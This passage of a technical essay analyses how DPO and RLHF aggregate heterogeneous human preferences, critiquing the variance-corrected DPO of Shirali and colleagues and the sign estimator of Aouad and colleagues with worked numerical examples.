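The Borda count describes the ranking without saying whose preferences the fitted reward reflects. Aouad and colleagues answer that question for rewards that are linear in some features of the response, such as the last hidden layer of a language model. A user is then a vector $\theta$ of weights on those features. If $X$ is the difference between the features of two responses, the user's reward difference is $\theta\cdot X$. The vector we want is the plain average $\bar\theta=\mathbb{E}[\theta]$. If $X$ follows a normal distribution with mean zero across the sampled pairs, the standard method instead converges to a vector $\hat\theta$ with

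$$\hat\theta \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[w(\theta)\,\theta\big],\qquad w(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_X\big[\sigma'(\theta\cdot X)\big].$$

This formula comes from the same cancellation of errors as before, except that there is now one condition per feature instead of one per response:

$$\mathbb{E}_X\big[\sigma(\hat\theta\cdot X)\,X\big]=\mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathbb{E}_\theta[\sigma(\theta\cdot X)]\,X\big].$$

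For a normal $X$ with covariance $\Sigma$, Stein's lemma gives $\mathbb{E}_X[\sigma(\theta\cdot X)X]=w(\theta)\,\Sigma\theta$. Applying this to both sides and cancelling $\Sigma$ gives $w(\hat\theta)\,\hat\theta=\mathbb{E}_\theta[w(\theta)\theta]$, which is the formula with its constant made explicit.

The slope $\sigma'(t)$ equals $\sigma(t)(1-\sigma(t))$, the variance of a single choice when the reward difference is $t$. It peaks at 0.25 when both options are equally likely to be chosen and approaches zero as the choice becomes certain. So $w(\theta)$ measures how unpredictable the user's choices are, and users with firm preferences get the least weight.

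The next table gives the weight for users of different strengths, where strength means the standard deviation of the user's reward difference across sampled pairs. Influence is strength times weight. (These are numerical evaluations of the formula.)

| Strength of preference | Weight | Influence on the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.091 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.40 |

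As users' preferences get stronger, their weight tends to zero, but only in inverse proportion to that strength, so their influence levels off at about 0.40. Aouad and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the weighted contribution of the firmest users tends to zero and that the method ignores them in the limit. A user who feels a hundred times as strongly as another still has nearly twice as much influence, compared with a hundred times as much under a plain average. This is closer to giving everyone one vote than to ignoring the people who care most. It also matches the 70/30 example, in which multiplying the minority's dislike by ten hardly changed the win rate.

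The distortion can still be large. Suppose half of users care only about one feature, with strength 1, and the other half care only about an unrelated feature, with strength 10. The average vector weights the second feature ten times as heavily as the first, but the fitted vector weights it only 1.9 times as heavily.

If all users have equally firm preferences, their weights are equal and $\hat\theta$ points in the right direction, however much they disagree about what they want. It is too short, but this has the same effect as a larger β. So under these assumptions, the direction of the fitted reward is wrong only if users differ in how *strongly* they feel. This result depends on the features being normally distributed, which rules out small discrete sets of responses like the three summaries.

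### A randomly chosen annotator

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use the same linear rewards but drop the normality assumption. They find that each user's expected benefit from the trained model is the same as under a rule that answers each query by copying the choice of a randomly drawn annotator. This result assumes that the model meets the same mix of comparisons in deployment as in training, and that it picks between two responses with its fitted probabilities.

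This again follows from the cancellation of errors. If $\mu_X$ is the share of annotators' choices that went to the first response in a pair, training ensures that $\mathbb{E}_X[(\mu_X-\sigma(\hat\theta\cdot X))\,X]=0$. Multiplying by any user's vector $\theta$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_X\big[(\mu_X-\sigma(\hat\theta\cdot X))\;\theta\cdot X\big]=0,$$

so replacing the model's choices with those of random annotators changes nobody's expected reward. The result concerns a model that chooses as noisily as the annotators did. A small β makes the policy more decisive than that, and the equivalence no longer holds.

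Copying a random annotator treats people evenly in one sense, but it accounts for how strongly they feel only through how consistently they answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, if each annotator's share of the labels is the same for every query, any annotator can therefore gain by answering as though their preferences were stronger than they are. In the table above, an annotator of strength 1 who always picked their favourite would nearly double their influence.

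Wojtowicz and colleagues also ask whether a developer could fix the bias by reweighting the data. The answer depends on whether the weights can differ between annotators. With anonymous pooling, every annotator counts equally on every query, and at most one reward vector reproduces the resulting win rates exactly (ignoring directions that the comparisons never test). They write that anonymous training is therefore pinned to at most one parameter "regardless of how the query distribution is chosen". This applies only to exact fits. There may be no vector that fits exactly, and then training returns the closest fit, which depends on the query distribution because each query is weighted by how often it appears. A developer might hit on a distribution that gives the right answer, but could not identify it from the anonymous data.

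Individual weights, which let the developer choose how much of the data on each query comes from each annotator, are much more flexible. With them, a reward vector is reachable exactly when its reward difference on every query lies between the lowest and highest differences among the annotators. The developer can reach it by mixing the labels of the two annotators at the extremes, on each query, in the proportion that gives the required win rate. Every weighted average of the annotators' vectors satisfies this condition, including the plain average $\bar\theta$.

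In the divided population from the previous section, the target policy corresponds to a win rate of $\sigma(-0.2)\approx0.45$ for B. If 59% of the labels came from the majority who prefer B and 41% from the minority who prefer A, B would win at that rate, and unmodified DPO would return the target policy. But we needed both groups' rewards to calculate the 59%. So the loss function can produce the target policy, but information about who gave which label is missing.

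### How often this happens in survey data

The examples so far use invented rewards. Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effects in 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys, leaving out questions with fewer than three options. They sorted respondents into types by political leaning and estimated each type's rewards from how often its members chose each option. For this they used the Luce-Shepard model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options by making the probability of choosing an option proportional to the exponential of its reward. They computed win rates and Borda counts from these rewards, then searched for the smallest departure from equal sampling that would swap the order of any two options while keeping every option in the sample.

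The ranking could change in 306 questions (20%), and the top option in 136 (9%). Among the questions whose ranking could change, the median departure needed from equal sampling was 0.23 in total variation distance, meaning that 23% of the samples have to move from some options to others. Shirali and colleagues call this modest, but with four options it could mean cutting one from 25% of the samples to 2% and raising another from 25% to 48%, which is a big change for a survey. It would be less unusual for responses sampled from a language model, because their frequencies don't have to be close to equal.

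In one question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, from A (very likely) to D (not at all likely). Under equal sampling, the Borda count ranks C first, although each political group ranks it second or third. The average reward ranks D first. Moving 20% of the sampling changes the Borda winner. Shirali and colleagues picked this question to illustrate the problem, and report that the two rankings agree on most questions, possibly because the groups often answer similarly.

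The analysis treats a 60/40 split within a party as a mild preference shared by all its members, but the split could equally come from two groups with firm, opposing preferences, so the "average reward" may be wrong. The questions are also an awkward substitute for model responses, because someone who answers "not at all likely" is describing themselves rather than rating an answer they received. I trust the finding that Borda rankings can be sensitive to sampling more than the 20% figure.

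### When the standard objective is good enough

When reward differences are small, the logistic function is close to the line $\frac12+\frac t4$ and the bias nearly vanishes. Putting that line into the definition of the Borda count gives

$$B(y)\approx \tfrac12+\tfrac14\Big(\bar r(y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D}\big[\bar r(y')\big]\Big).$$

The last term is the same for every response, so the Borda count ranks responses by average reward regardless of the sampling distribution. The line is a good approximation for reward differences up to about 1, where it gives 0.75 instead of 0.73. At a difference of 2 it gives 1 instead of 0.88, and beyond that it exceeds 1 and is no longer a probability. When two responses are nearly tied on average, even a small error can reverse their order, as in the summary example, but choosing the wrong one then loses little average reward.

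Large differences are also harmless if they are the same for all users. The harm depends on how much $\Delta_u$ varies between users and how sharply $\sigma$ curves over that range.

Wojtowicz and colleagues found limited welfare loss in four real datasets, which covered people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses, the last from 2,387 annotators. They fitted a preference vector to each person and measured the welfare lost by copying a random person's preferred choice, the rule that anonymous training approaches as annotators become more consistent. The most damaging pattern, in which a small group with very strong preferences faces a large majority with weak opposing ones, did not generally arise. People differed mostly in the strength of their preferences in the kidney and food data, but also in the direction of those preferences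 in the trolley and language-model data.

Finding this out took a record of each person's own choices, which anonymous comparisons don't provide.

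## Correcting the objective for the spread of preferences

Shirali and colleagues make the smallest correction to DPO by adding a variance term to its likelihood, which gives first-order corrected DPO. This method works well when users disagree mildly, but it can make DPO's error worse when a small group has strong preferences and the majority has weak ones.

### The extra term

Write $\bar\Delta=\mathbb{E}_u[\Delta_u]$ for the average reward difference between $y_1$ and $y_2$, and $V=\mathrm{Var}_u[\Delta_u]$ for its variance across users. A Taylor expansion of the logistic function around $\bar\Delta$ gives

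$$\sigma(\Delta_u)\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\sigma'(\bar\Delta)\,(\Delta_u-\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,(\Delta_u-\bar\Delta)^2.$$

Now average over users. Deviations from an average cancel out, so the middle term disappears, and the squared deviations average to $V$:

$$\mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)]\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V.$$

DPO keeps only $\sigma(\bar\Delta)$. The variance term is the first nonzero term it leaves out, so the method is called "first-order" even though that term contains a second derivative.

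To train a policy with this formula, we need to replace the unknown $\bar\Delta$ with something that the policy determines. For the target policy, $\bar\Delta$ equals the difference between the induced rewards of the two responses. So let $h=\hat r_\pi(x,y_1)-\hat r_\pi(x,y_2)$ and predict that $y_1$ wins with probability

$$P_\alpha(h)=\sigma(h)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\sigma''(h)\,V.$$

As in DPO, the developer then looks for the policy that makes the observed comparisons most likely. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives DPO, and the Taylor expansion gives $\alpha=1$.

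The second derivative $\sigma''(h)$ is negative when $h$ is positive and positive when $h$ is negative, so the extra term always pulls the predicted win rate towards one half. Disagreement often does the same to real win rates. Suppose half of users prefer $y_1$ by 4 and the other half are indifferent. The average difference is 2, which would produce a win rate of 88% if everyone shared it, but the actual win rate is 74%. From that win rate, DPO estimates an average difference of only 1.05. With the correction and the true variance of 4, the estimate is 2.11.

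### How accurate the approximation is

Taylor's theorem bounds the error in the predicted win rate. The third derivative of $\sigma$ never exceeds $\frac18$ in absolute value, so at the true average and with $\alpha=1$,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)]-P_1(\bar\Delta)\big|\le\frac{\mathbb{E}_u\,|\Delta_u-\bar\Delta|^3}{48}.$$

The same reasoning bounds DPO's error by about $V/20.8$, because the second derivative never exceeds 0.096. The corrected formula has the smaller error bound when $\mathbb{E}_u|\Delta_u-\bar\Delta|^3$ is less than about $2.31\,V$. With two equally large groups, this holds when each group's $\Delta_u$ is within about 2.31 of the average $\bar\Delta$.

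The bound applies to the predicted win rate, but the developer cares about the fitted reward difference because it determines the policy. The table below compares the two for four populations. The first three rows and the last three are calculated from the formulas above for a single pair of responses, with unlimited data, the true variance and $\alpha=1$. The third population is the divided one from before. The fourth comes from the comparison of medium with short summaries, where two types prefer medium by 1 and the third prefers short by 3.

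| | Half +1.5, half +0.5 | Half +4, half 0 | 70% +1, 30% −3 | Two thirds +1, one third −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual win rate | 0.720 | 0.741 | 0.526 | 0.503 |
| DPO's prediction at the true average | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.450 | 0.417 |
| Corrected prediction at the true average | 0.720 | 0.721 | 0.492 | 0.489 |
| True average difference | 1 | 2 | −0.20 | −0.33 |
| Difference fitted by DPO | 0.945 | 1.05 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
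| Difference fitted with the correction | 1.002 | 2.11 | 0.50 | 0.11 |

In all four populations, the corrected formula predicts the win rate better than DPO's formula does when both use the true average. In the first two, the fitted difference is also much more accurate. In the other two, DPO ranks the wrong response higher, and the correction widens the gap.

The effect on the policy can be severe. In the divided population, when the reference policy makes the two responses equally likely and β = 0.1, the target policy gives the majority's choice a probability of 0.12. DPO gives it 0.74, and the corrected version 0.99.

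### Why a better approximation can give a worse answer

The second derivative of the logistic function is $\sigma''(h)=\sigma(h)(1-\sigma(h))(1-2\sigma(h))$. Substituting this into the corrected prediction gives

$$P_\alpha(h)-\tfrac12=\Big(\sigma(h)-\tfrac12\Big)\Big(1-\alpha V\,\sigma(h)\big(1-\sigma(h)\big)\Big).$$

The first factor is DPO's predicted lead over an even split, and the second shrinks it. Since $\sigma(h)(1-\sigma(h))$ is at most $\frac14$, the second factor is positive when $\alpha V<4$. The corrected prediction is then above one half exactly when $h$ is positive, so if a response wins 52.6% of its comparisons, the fitted $h$ must be positive, whatever the true average is.

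For a single pair with $\alpha V<4$, the correction can only move DPO's fitted difference further from zero, so it can't change which response ranks higher. The correction helps if that difference has the right sign, as it does in the first two populations.

In the divided population, the corrected formula predicts a win rate of 0.492 at the true average of −0.2, while the actual rate is 0.526. This gap of 0.034 is less than half of DPO's 0.076. But near $h=0$ the corrected prediction rises by only 0.04 per unit of $h$, compared with 0.25 for DPO, so closing even a small gap requires a large change in $h$, and the fit ends up at +0.50. As $V$ approaches 4, the slope at $h=0$ approaches zero, so a bound on the win-rate error barely constrains the reward difference. Shirali and colleagues don't bound how far the corrected policy can be from the target policy.

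The correction has trouble with skewed preferences because variance measures how spread out the preferences are but not which side has the strong ones. A minority that strongly dislikes a response contributes as much to $V$ as a minority that strongly likes it. The third-order error vanishes when preferences are symmetric around their average, which is why the correction works so well in the first population.

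Adding another Taylor term to account for skew doesn't solve this in general. In the divided population, the next term changes the predicted win rate at the true average from 0.492 to 0.599. The actual rate is 0.526, so this overshoots by about as much as DPO undershoots. The Taylor series of $\sigma$ around $\bar\Delta$ converges only for deviations smaller than $\sqrt{\pi^2+\bar\Delta^2}$, or about 3.14 when the responses are nearly tied. The minority in the divided population is 2.8 from the average, just within this limit. For users beyond the limit, adding more terms eventually makes the approximation worse.

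Aouad and colleagues showed that standard training reduces the influence of people with strong preferences. The correction does not reliably restore that influence either. These people regain some of it if they are on the winning side, but if they are on the losing side, the correction amplifies the majority that outvoted them.

The correction therefore suits users who agree on which response is better but differ in how much they care. *MixDPO* (2026) addresses such differences. It criticises existing methods for assuming that choices are equally sensitive to rewards in every training example. But in the language-model data that Wojtowicz and colleagues analysed, people also disagreed about which response was better.

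### Large variances

If $\alpha V$ exceeds 4, the shrinking factor becomes negative near $h=0$, and the predicted win rate falls as $h$ increases before rising again. Several values of $h$ can then fit the same win rate. Two equal groups whose reward differences are 4 apart, for example, give a variance of 4. In the earlier example where the sampling of a third response decided the winner, the variance for $y_1$ against $y_2$ is 30.25.

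In the summaries example, with $\alpha=2$ and the true variances, three policies reproduce every win rate exactly. They place medium ahead of the other lengths by 1.61, behind by 0.016, and behind by 1.58, while the true average places it behind by 0.33. The policy that training finds depends on where it starts, and we cannot tell from the data which is best.

When $\alpha V$ exceeds 16, $P_\alpha(h)$ can be negative or greater than 1 for some values of $h$, so it isn't a probability and its logarithm may not exist. Shirali and colleagues replace $\log z$ with $\log(\max\{z,\epsilon\})$ for a small $\epsilon$ to keep the computation stable. This prevents an error, but the loss is flat wherever the replacement takes effect, so it provides no gradient for improving the policy.

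### How the correction can repair a ranking

With more than two responses, the correction can change their order even if $\alpha V$ is below 4 for every pair. DPO has to fit all the win rates with one set of rewards, and disagreement shrinks some win rates more than others, so undoing the shrinkage can change which rewards fit best.

Suppose everyone gives a bad response a reward of 0 and a plain response a reward of 1. Half of users give a bold response 2.6 and the other half give it −0.4, so its average is 1.1, slightly higher than the plain response's. The bold response wins 51.5% of direct comparisons with the plain one. But the plain response beats the bad one 73% of the time, while the bold response beats it only 67% of the time, because half of users dislike it. If all three are sampled equally often, the plain response has a Borda count of 0.572 and the bold one 0.560, so DPO ranks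 the plain response first.

The variance is 2.25 for both pairs that include the bold response and 0 for the remaining pair. When we fit each pair separately with the correction, the win rates give the following differences.

| | True average difference | Fitted by DPO | Fitted with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold minus plain | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Bold minus bad | 1.10 | 0.69 | 1.23 |
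| Plain minus bad | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

No set of rewards matches all three corrected differences exactly, but the best fit now ranks the bold response first. DPO ranked it second because it greatly underestimated the bold response's lead over the bad one. In this example, preferences for the bold response are symmetric around their average, so the correction moves the estimated differences in the right direction.

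### Two answers from the same person

All of these calculations used the true variance, which the developer doesn't know. Anonymous comparisons don't determine the spread of preferences, just as they don't determine the average. Shirali and colleagues prove that no M-estimator can estimate $V$ consistently without information about the annotators (Proposition 5.2). M-estimators choose an estimate by minimising a loss summed over the data points, and most practical learning methods are M-estimators.

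The proof takes the limit of infinite data. Each anonymous comparison comes from a random user, so the average loss depends on the population only through the win rates $\mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)]$. Two populations with the same win rates therefore have the same loss-minimising estimate, even if their variances differ.

The impossibility extends beyond M-estimators. The divided and uniform populations have variances of 3.36 and 0, but their anonymous data are indistinguishable, so no estimator can be consistent for both. In the exceptional two-type case that Zhang and colleagues studied, the win rates determine the variance, but they also determine the target policy, so the developer doesn't need an approximate correction.

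Shirali and colleagues get around the problem with a dataset in which every comparison is paired with another by the same person. The dataset doesn't have to identify the annotator or their type. The method has four steps:

1. Train a model $J$ on the pairs of comparisons. It takes two comparisons as input and predicts the probability that one person picks the first response in both.
2. With enough data, $J$ approaches the average over users of $\sigma(\Delta_u)\,\sigma(\Delta'_u)$, where $\Delta_u$ and $\Delta'_u$ are the user's reward differences in the two comparisons. This assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their type.
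3. Give $J$ the same comparison twice to get $J_1=\mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)^2]$. Then give it the comparison and its reverse to get $J_2=\mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)(1-\sigma(\Delta_u))]$. These two add up to the win rate, so the variance of users' choice probabilities is $W=J_1-(J_1+J_2)^2$.
4. Convert $W$ into a variance of reward differences. Near the average, a small change in the reward difference changes the choice probability by $\sigma'(\bar\Delta)$ times as much, so the estimate is

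$$V\approx\frac{J_1-(J_1+J_2)^2}{\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2}.$$

This is Lemma 5.3 in Shirali and colleagues' paper. The calculation of $W$ in step 3 is exact, but step 4 treats the logistic function as a straight line over the whole range of users' preferences. They drop the third-order error because the correction already ignores terms of that order. This is reasonable when users' preferences are similar, but less so when they vary widely. Training again replaces the unknown $\bar\Delta$ with the policy's own $h$, so the estimate of $V$ changes with the policy.

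The next table repeats the earlier calculation with variances from the lemma instead of the true ones.

| | Half +1.5, half +0.5 | Half +4, half 0 | 70% +1, 30% −3 | Two thirds +1, one third −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True variance | 0.25 | 4 | 3.36 | 3.56 |
| Variance from the lemma at the true average | 0.246 | 5.27 | 1.60 | 1.76 |
| True average difference | 1 | 2 | −0.20 | −0.33 |
| Fitted difference, variance from the lemma | 1.001 | 1.56 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

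The lemma is almost exact for the mild disagreement. In the last two populations, it gives about half the true variance. This underestimate happens to limit the damage, but the sign is still wrong and the result is still worse than DPO's. In the second population, no value of $h$ reproduces the actual win rate (the closest fit is 1.56), because $\sigma'(h)$ shrinks as $h$ grows, so the estimated variance grows and eventually pulls the prediction back down. For the same reason, the first population has a second perfect fit at about $h=4.0$. Training starts from the reference policy, where every $h$ is zero, so it would probably find the fit near 1 first.

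The estimate can also be noisy. An error of 0.001 in $W$ becomes an error of 0.016 in $V$ when $\bar\Delta=0$, but 3.2 when $\bar\Delta=4$, because the slope in the lemma's denominator is much smaller there.

Another difficulty is that the formula needs $J$ for the same question asked twice, but most annotators who give two answers will have answered different questions, so $J$ must generalise from different questions to repeated ones. Asking the same question twice would avoid this, but if indifferent annotators all remembered and repeated their first answer, the lemma would give a variance of 4 even though their preferences don't vary.

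### What two answers still leave unknown

Even when $J$ is known exactly, it doesn't always determine the variance. In one of the earlier populations, 30.5% of users prefer B by 6.91 and 69.5% prefer A by 0.76. This population has the same win rate and self-contradiction as the divided population, so it has the same $J_1$ and $J_2$, apart from rounding. But its true variance is about 12.5, while the divided population's is 3.36.

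The correction gets the same input in both cases, so it fits the same reward difference of about 0.17, although the true averages are 1.6 and −0.2. Pairs of answers therefore let us estimate the variance of choice probabilities consistently, but not, in general, the variance of reward differences. The claim that paired data get around Proposition 5.2 holds only to the order of the Taylor approximation.

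Developers also can't easily tell from the estimated variance whether the correction is safe to use. For the divided population, the estimate is 1.6, which would pass a check that the variance is well below 4, but the correction makes DPO's policy worse.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* draws a related conclusion from the econometrics literature: binary comparisons don't identify users' underlying preferences, even with infinitely many users, if each user makes only finitely many comparisons. Rankings of three or more responses do identify them, even when the rankings are incomplete. Asking annotators for such rankings may therefore be more useful than improving the estimate of $V$.

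### The synthetic experiment

Shirali and colleagues tested the correction in a small artificial environment where they could calculate the target policy. Prompts and responses are both numbers from 1 to 40, arranged in a circle so that 40 is next to 1. Three equally common types of user differ in their favourite response. One type prefers the same number as the prompt, another prefers the number 10 above it, and the third prefers the number 10 below it. Each type's reward falls linearly with distance from its favourite response until the reward reaches zero.

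Only the offset between response and prompt matters, so they could average over prompts and plot each policy as a curve over the offset. They used a uniform reference policy, β = 1 and a large dataset of uniformly sampled prompts and responses. Annotators followed the Bradley-Terry model. For the corrected version, they also trained the joint model $J$ and estimated the variance with the lemma, rather than using the true variance.

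The target policy favours offsets near −10 and 10, but DPO favours offsets near 0, the compromise between the two outer types. Like the target, the corrected policy favours −10 and 10 at $\alpha=1$, and it favours them more strongly at $\alpha=2$. Shirali and colleagues conclude that a stronger correction brings the policy closer to the target. They attribute small departures from the theory to limited data and imperfect optimisation.

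This is evidence that the correction can reverse a wrong ranking without being given the true variances. It probably works here as it does in the example with the bold response, because each response competes against 39 others, many of them nobody's favourite, and DPO underestimates how far contested responses lead those alternatives. But the environment is close to ideal for the method. The outer types mirror each other, every type is equally common, and rewards are simple functions of a single number, which makes it easier for $J$ to generalise.

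The summary example also has two outer types and a middle one, but the result is different. With $\alpha=1$, the correction keeps medium summaries in first place and increases their lead, whether we use the true variances or those from the lemma. Whether the compromise wins therefore depends on the exact rewards and on the other responses in the comparison, and one environment can't show how often the correction helps.

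The better performance of $\alpha=2$ over $\alpha=1$ also needs an explanation, since the theoretical value is 1. One possibility is that the lemma underestimates the variance, as it does by about half in two of the populations above, and doubling $\alpha$ roughly compensates. Another is that a larger $\alpha$ raises $\alpha V$ above 4 for some pairs, where the correction can reverse an order for reasons that have little to do with the Taylor expansion. Rerunning the experiment with the true variances would help separate these explanations. Until someone does, the result is weak support for using a large $\alpha$ elsewhere.

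### Use on language models

In the February 2025 version of their paper, Shirali and colleagues also fine-tune a language model, Llama-3-8B, on comparisons relabelled by simulated users. They compare ordinary training with the consensus loss, which uses only comparisons on which all user types agree. They don't test the first-order correction in this experiment, so that version's only evidence for the correction comes from the environment with 40 prompts.

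A test on a language model would be harder. $J$ would need to take two prompts and four responses as input and predict how one person would judge both pairs of responses. To estimate $V$, it would also have to predict accurately in cases where the two questions are the same, which might be rare or absent in its training data. Even the small environment has 64,000 possible combinations of a prompt and two responses, so if the two questions are drawn independently, they will be the same only about once in 64,000 draws.

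Simulated users would still be useful for such a test, because their rewards provide a known target. Some of the simulated populations should have skewed preferences, such as a large group with a mild preference and a small group that strongly disagrees, because a test with only symmetric disagreement would favour the correction. The test should also measure the probabilities that the policy gives to responses as well as their ranking, since the correction can leave a wrong ranking unchanged while making the policy much more confident in it.

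## Recovering the ranking without the reward scale

The variance correction estimates how far apart two responses are, and it needs two answers from each annotator. The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues works with anonymous comparisons because it estimates only which response is better on average. Anonymous comparisons aren't enough to determine even that for every population, so the method assumes that people's departures from the average preference are symmetric.

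### Why the majority is right under symmetry

A user's reward difference between $y_1$ and $y_2$ is $\Delta_u=\bar\Delta+\varepsilon_u$, where $\bar\Delta$ is the average and $\varepsilon_u$ is the user's departure from it. The symmetry assumption is that $\varepsilon_u$ and $-\varepsilon_u$ have the same distribution, so for every user who favours $y_1$ by some amount more than average, another favours it by the same amount less than average.

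Match each user with this mirror image. Their reward differences are $\bar\Delta+\varepsilon$ and $\bar\Delta-\varepsilon$, and because $\sigma(-t)=1-\sigma(t)$,

$$\sigma(\bar\Delta+\varepsilon)+\sigma(\bar\Delta-\varepsilon)-1=\sigma(\varepsilon+\bar\Delta)-\sigma(\varepsilon-\bar\Delta).$$

Since $\sigma$ is increasing, the right-hand side is positive exactly when $\bar\Delta>0$. So each matched couple picks $y_1$ more than half the time exactly when $y_1$ is better on average, and so does the whole population. The proof works for any increasing choice curve with $\sigma(-t)=1-\sigma(t)$, so it doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry model.

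In economics, *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) shows a related result. If a population's preferences are distributed symmetrically, and the noise in its answers is symmetric and independent of those preferences, then its aggregate answers look the same as those of one person who holds the mean preference and answers noisily.

### From cross-entropy to classification loss

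DPO and ordinary reward modelling minimise cross-entropy, which rewards a model for matching the size of each win rate. Under symmetry the size can mislead, because disagreement pulls some win rates towards one half more than others, but the side of one half is always right. Aouad and colleagues therefore use a loss that depends only on the side. Let $Y=1$ if the annotator chose $y_1$ and $Y=0$ otherwise. The sign estimator looks for the scoring function $s$ that minimises

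$$\mathcal L_{0\text{-}1}(s)=-\,\mathbb E\big[(2Y-1)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(s(y_1)-s(y_2)\big)\big].$$

Minimising this loss is the same as minimising the number of comparisons that the score predicts wrongly. If $y_1$ has win rate $p$, the average of $2Y-1$ is $2p-1$, so the pair contributes least to the loss when the score ranks the majority's choice higher. Under symmetry, the average reward $\bar r$ does this for every pair. It therefore minimises the loss, and any other minimiser must put every sampled pair in the same order, apart from ties.

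The sampling distribution sets how much each pair counts, but this doesn't matter when one ranking satisfies every pair. In the earlier example with two equally common user types, the Borda winner depended on how often annotators saw $y_3$. Two equally large types are always symmetric around their midpoint, so the sign estimator recovers the correct order, $y_2$, $y_1$, $y_3$, however the developer samples the pairs. It may need a lot of data, though, because the win rate of $y_2$ over $y_1$ is only 50.2%. Even reducing the standard error to the size of the margin over 50% takes about 56,000 comparisons of that pair.

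In voting terms, changing the loss replaces Borda count with Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. With only two responses, both rules give the same ranking, so any advantage over DPO must come from comparing more than two responses or from sharing parameters across responses.

### Linear rewards

With linear rewards, the goal is to recover the direction of the average user vector $\bar\theta$. Aouad and colleagues give an example in which symmetry alone isn't enough for standard training to do this. Half the users have the vector $(2,-1)$ and half have $(0,1)$, so the average is $(1,0)$. Standard training gives less weight to users with firmer preferences. With standard normal feature differences, the weights are 0.141 for the first half and 0.207 for the second, and the fitted vector is 13° away from the average, however much data the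 developer collects. The sign estimator converges to the direction of the average.

The guarantees for linear rewards need more than symmetry:

- The feature differences between sampled responses must vary continuously and cover a neighbourhood of zero. Otherwise several directions could order all the sampled pairs identically, and the data couldn't distinguish them.
- For the error bound, the feature differences must also be bounded, with a bounded density.
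- In every direction, at least a fixed share of users must have preferences close to the average.

The last condition rules out two distant camps with nobody in between. Suppose half of users prefer $y_1$ by 11 and half prefer $y_2$ by 9. This population is symmetric and $y_1$ is better by 1 on average, but its win rate is only 50.005%. Reducing the standard error to the gap between that rate and 50% would take nearly 90 million comparisons. So symmetry makes the ranking identifiable without making it easy to learn, which is consistent with the impossibility theorem of Shirali and colleagues.

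Under all these conditions, the angle between the estimate and $\bar\theta$ shrinks roughly like $(d/n)^{1/3}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. The cube root comes from comparing the loss added by a wrong direction with the sampling noise. A direction that is wrong by a small angle $\alpha$ misorders a share of pairs proportional to $\alpha$. Those pairs are nearly tied, with win rates within about $\alpha$ of one half, so the mistake raises the true loss by only about $\alpha^2$. The sampling noise in the loss on those pairs is about $\sqrt{\alpha/n}$. The mistake becomes detectable once $\alpha^2$ exceeds $\sqrt{\alpha/n}$, which happens when $\alpha$ exceeds $n^{-1/3}$. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for an ordinary estimator.

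Econometricians have used the same objective, called maximum score, since Charles Manski introduced it in 1975 (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation*). Manski assumed only that the error in a person's choice has a median of zero given the options. In preference learning, that error combines the user's departure from the average with the randomness of a single choice. Symmetry ensures that its median is zero, but asymmetric populations can also meet the condition. The maximum score estimator has the same cube-root rate and an unusual limiting distribution, so the standard bootstrap is invalid for measuring its uncertainty.

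### Training with a loss that has no slope

The classification loss is flat except where a score difference changes sign, so gradient descent has no nonzero gradient to use, and finding the exact minimum is NP-hard in general. Aouad and colleagues replace $\mathrm{sign}(t)$ with the smooth curve $2\sigma(\lambda t)-1$ and raise $\lambda$ from 1 to 15 during training, which brings the curve closer to a step. Joel Horowitz proposed a smoothed version of maximum score in 1992. According to *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand* (2019), his estimator converges faster than the cube-root rate under extra smoothness assumptions. However, the smoothed loss is still not convex, so training can stop at a local minimum, whereas the error bound of Aouad and colleagues applies to exact minimisers.

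A convex loss would be easier to optimise than the sign function, but the obvious choice, logistic loss, brings back standard training. Liu and colleagues show that a smooth convex loss recovers the right direction when the feature differences have a suitable distribution, such as the normal, and the win rate depends on a pair only through its average reward difference. Disagreement usually breaks the second condition. In the example with vectors $(2,-1)$ and $(0,1)$, the average reward difference depends only on the first feature, but the win rate depends on both.

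### The experiment with digital twins

To measure the error, Aouad and colleagues needed a population whose average preference they knew. They used 200 "digital twins", language-model personas built from real US survey respondents' answers to about 500 questions. They prompted GPT-4o-mini with each persona's survey summary and recorded its probability of preferring one response to another, using 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They then fitted a linear reward for each persona on 2,880 features from the last hidden layer of another model, gpt-oss-20b. They treated the average of the 200 fitted vectors as the true average preference and used simulated choices by the personas as training data.

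With 200,000 comparisons, the sign estimator reduced the angular error from 63° under standard RLHF to 41°. The share of pairs on which the learned reward disagreed with the true average fell from 11.6% to 8.2%. Aouad and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about 40%, but the rates in their table give a 29% reduction. When they multiplied the variance of the personas' preferences by 12, the angular errors rose to 74° for standard RLHF and 50° for the sign estimator, and the disagreement rates rose to 18% and 11%.

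The disagreement rate probably indicates practical harm better than the angle does. If feature differences pointed equally often in all directions, a vector 63° from the true one would misorder 35% of pairs. The actual rate is 12%, which suggests that much of the angular error lies in directions that rarely distinguish real responses.

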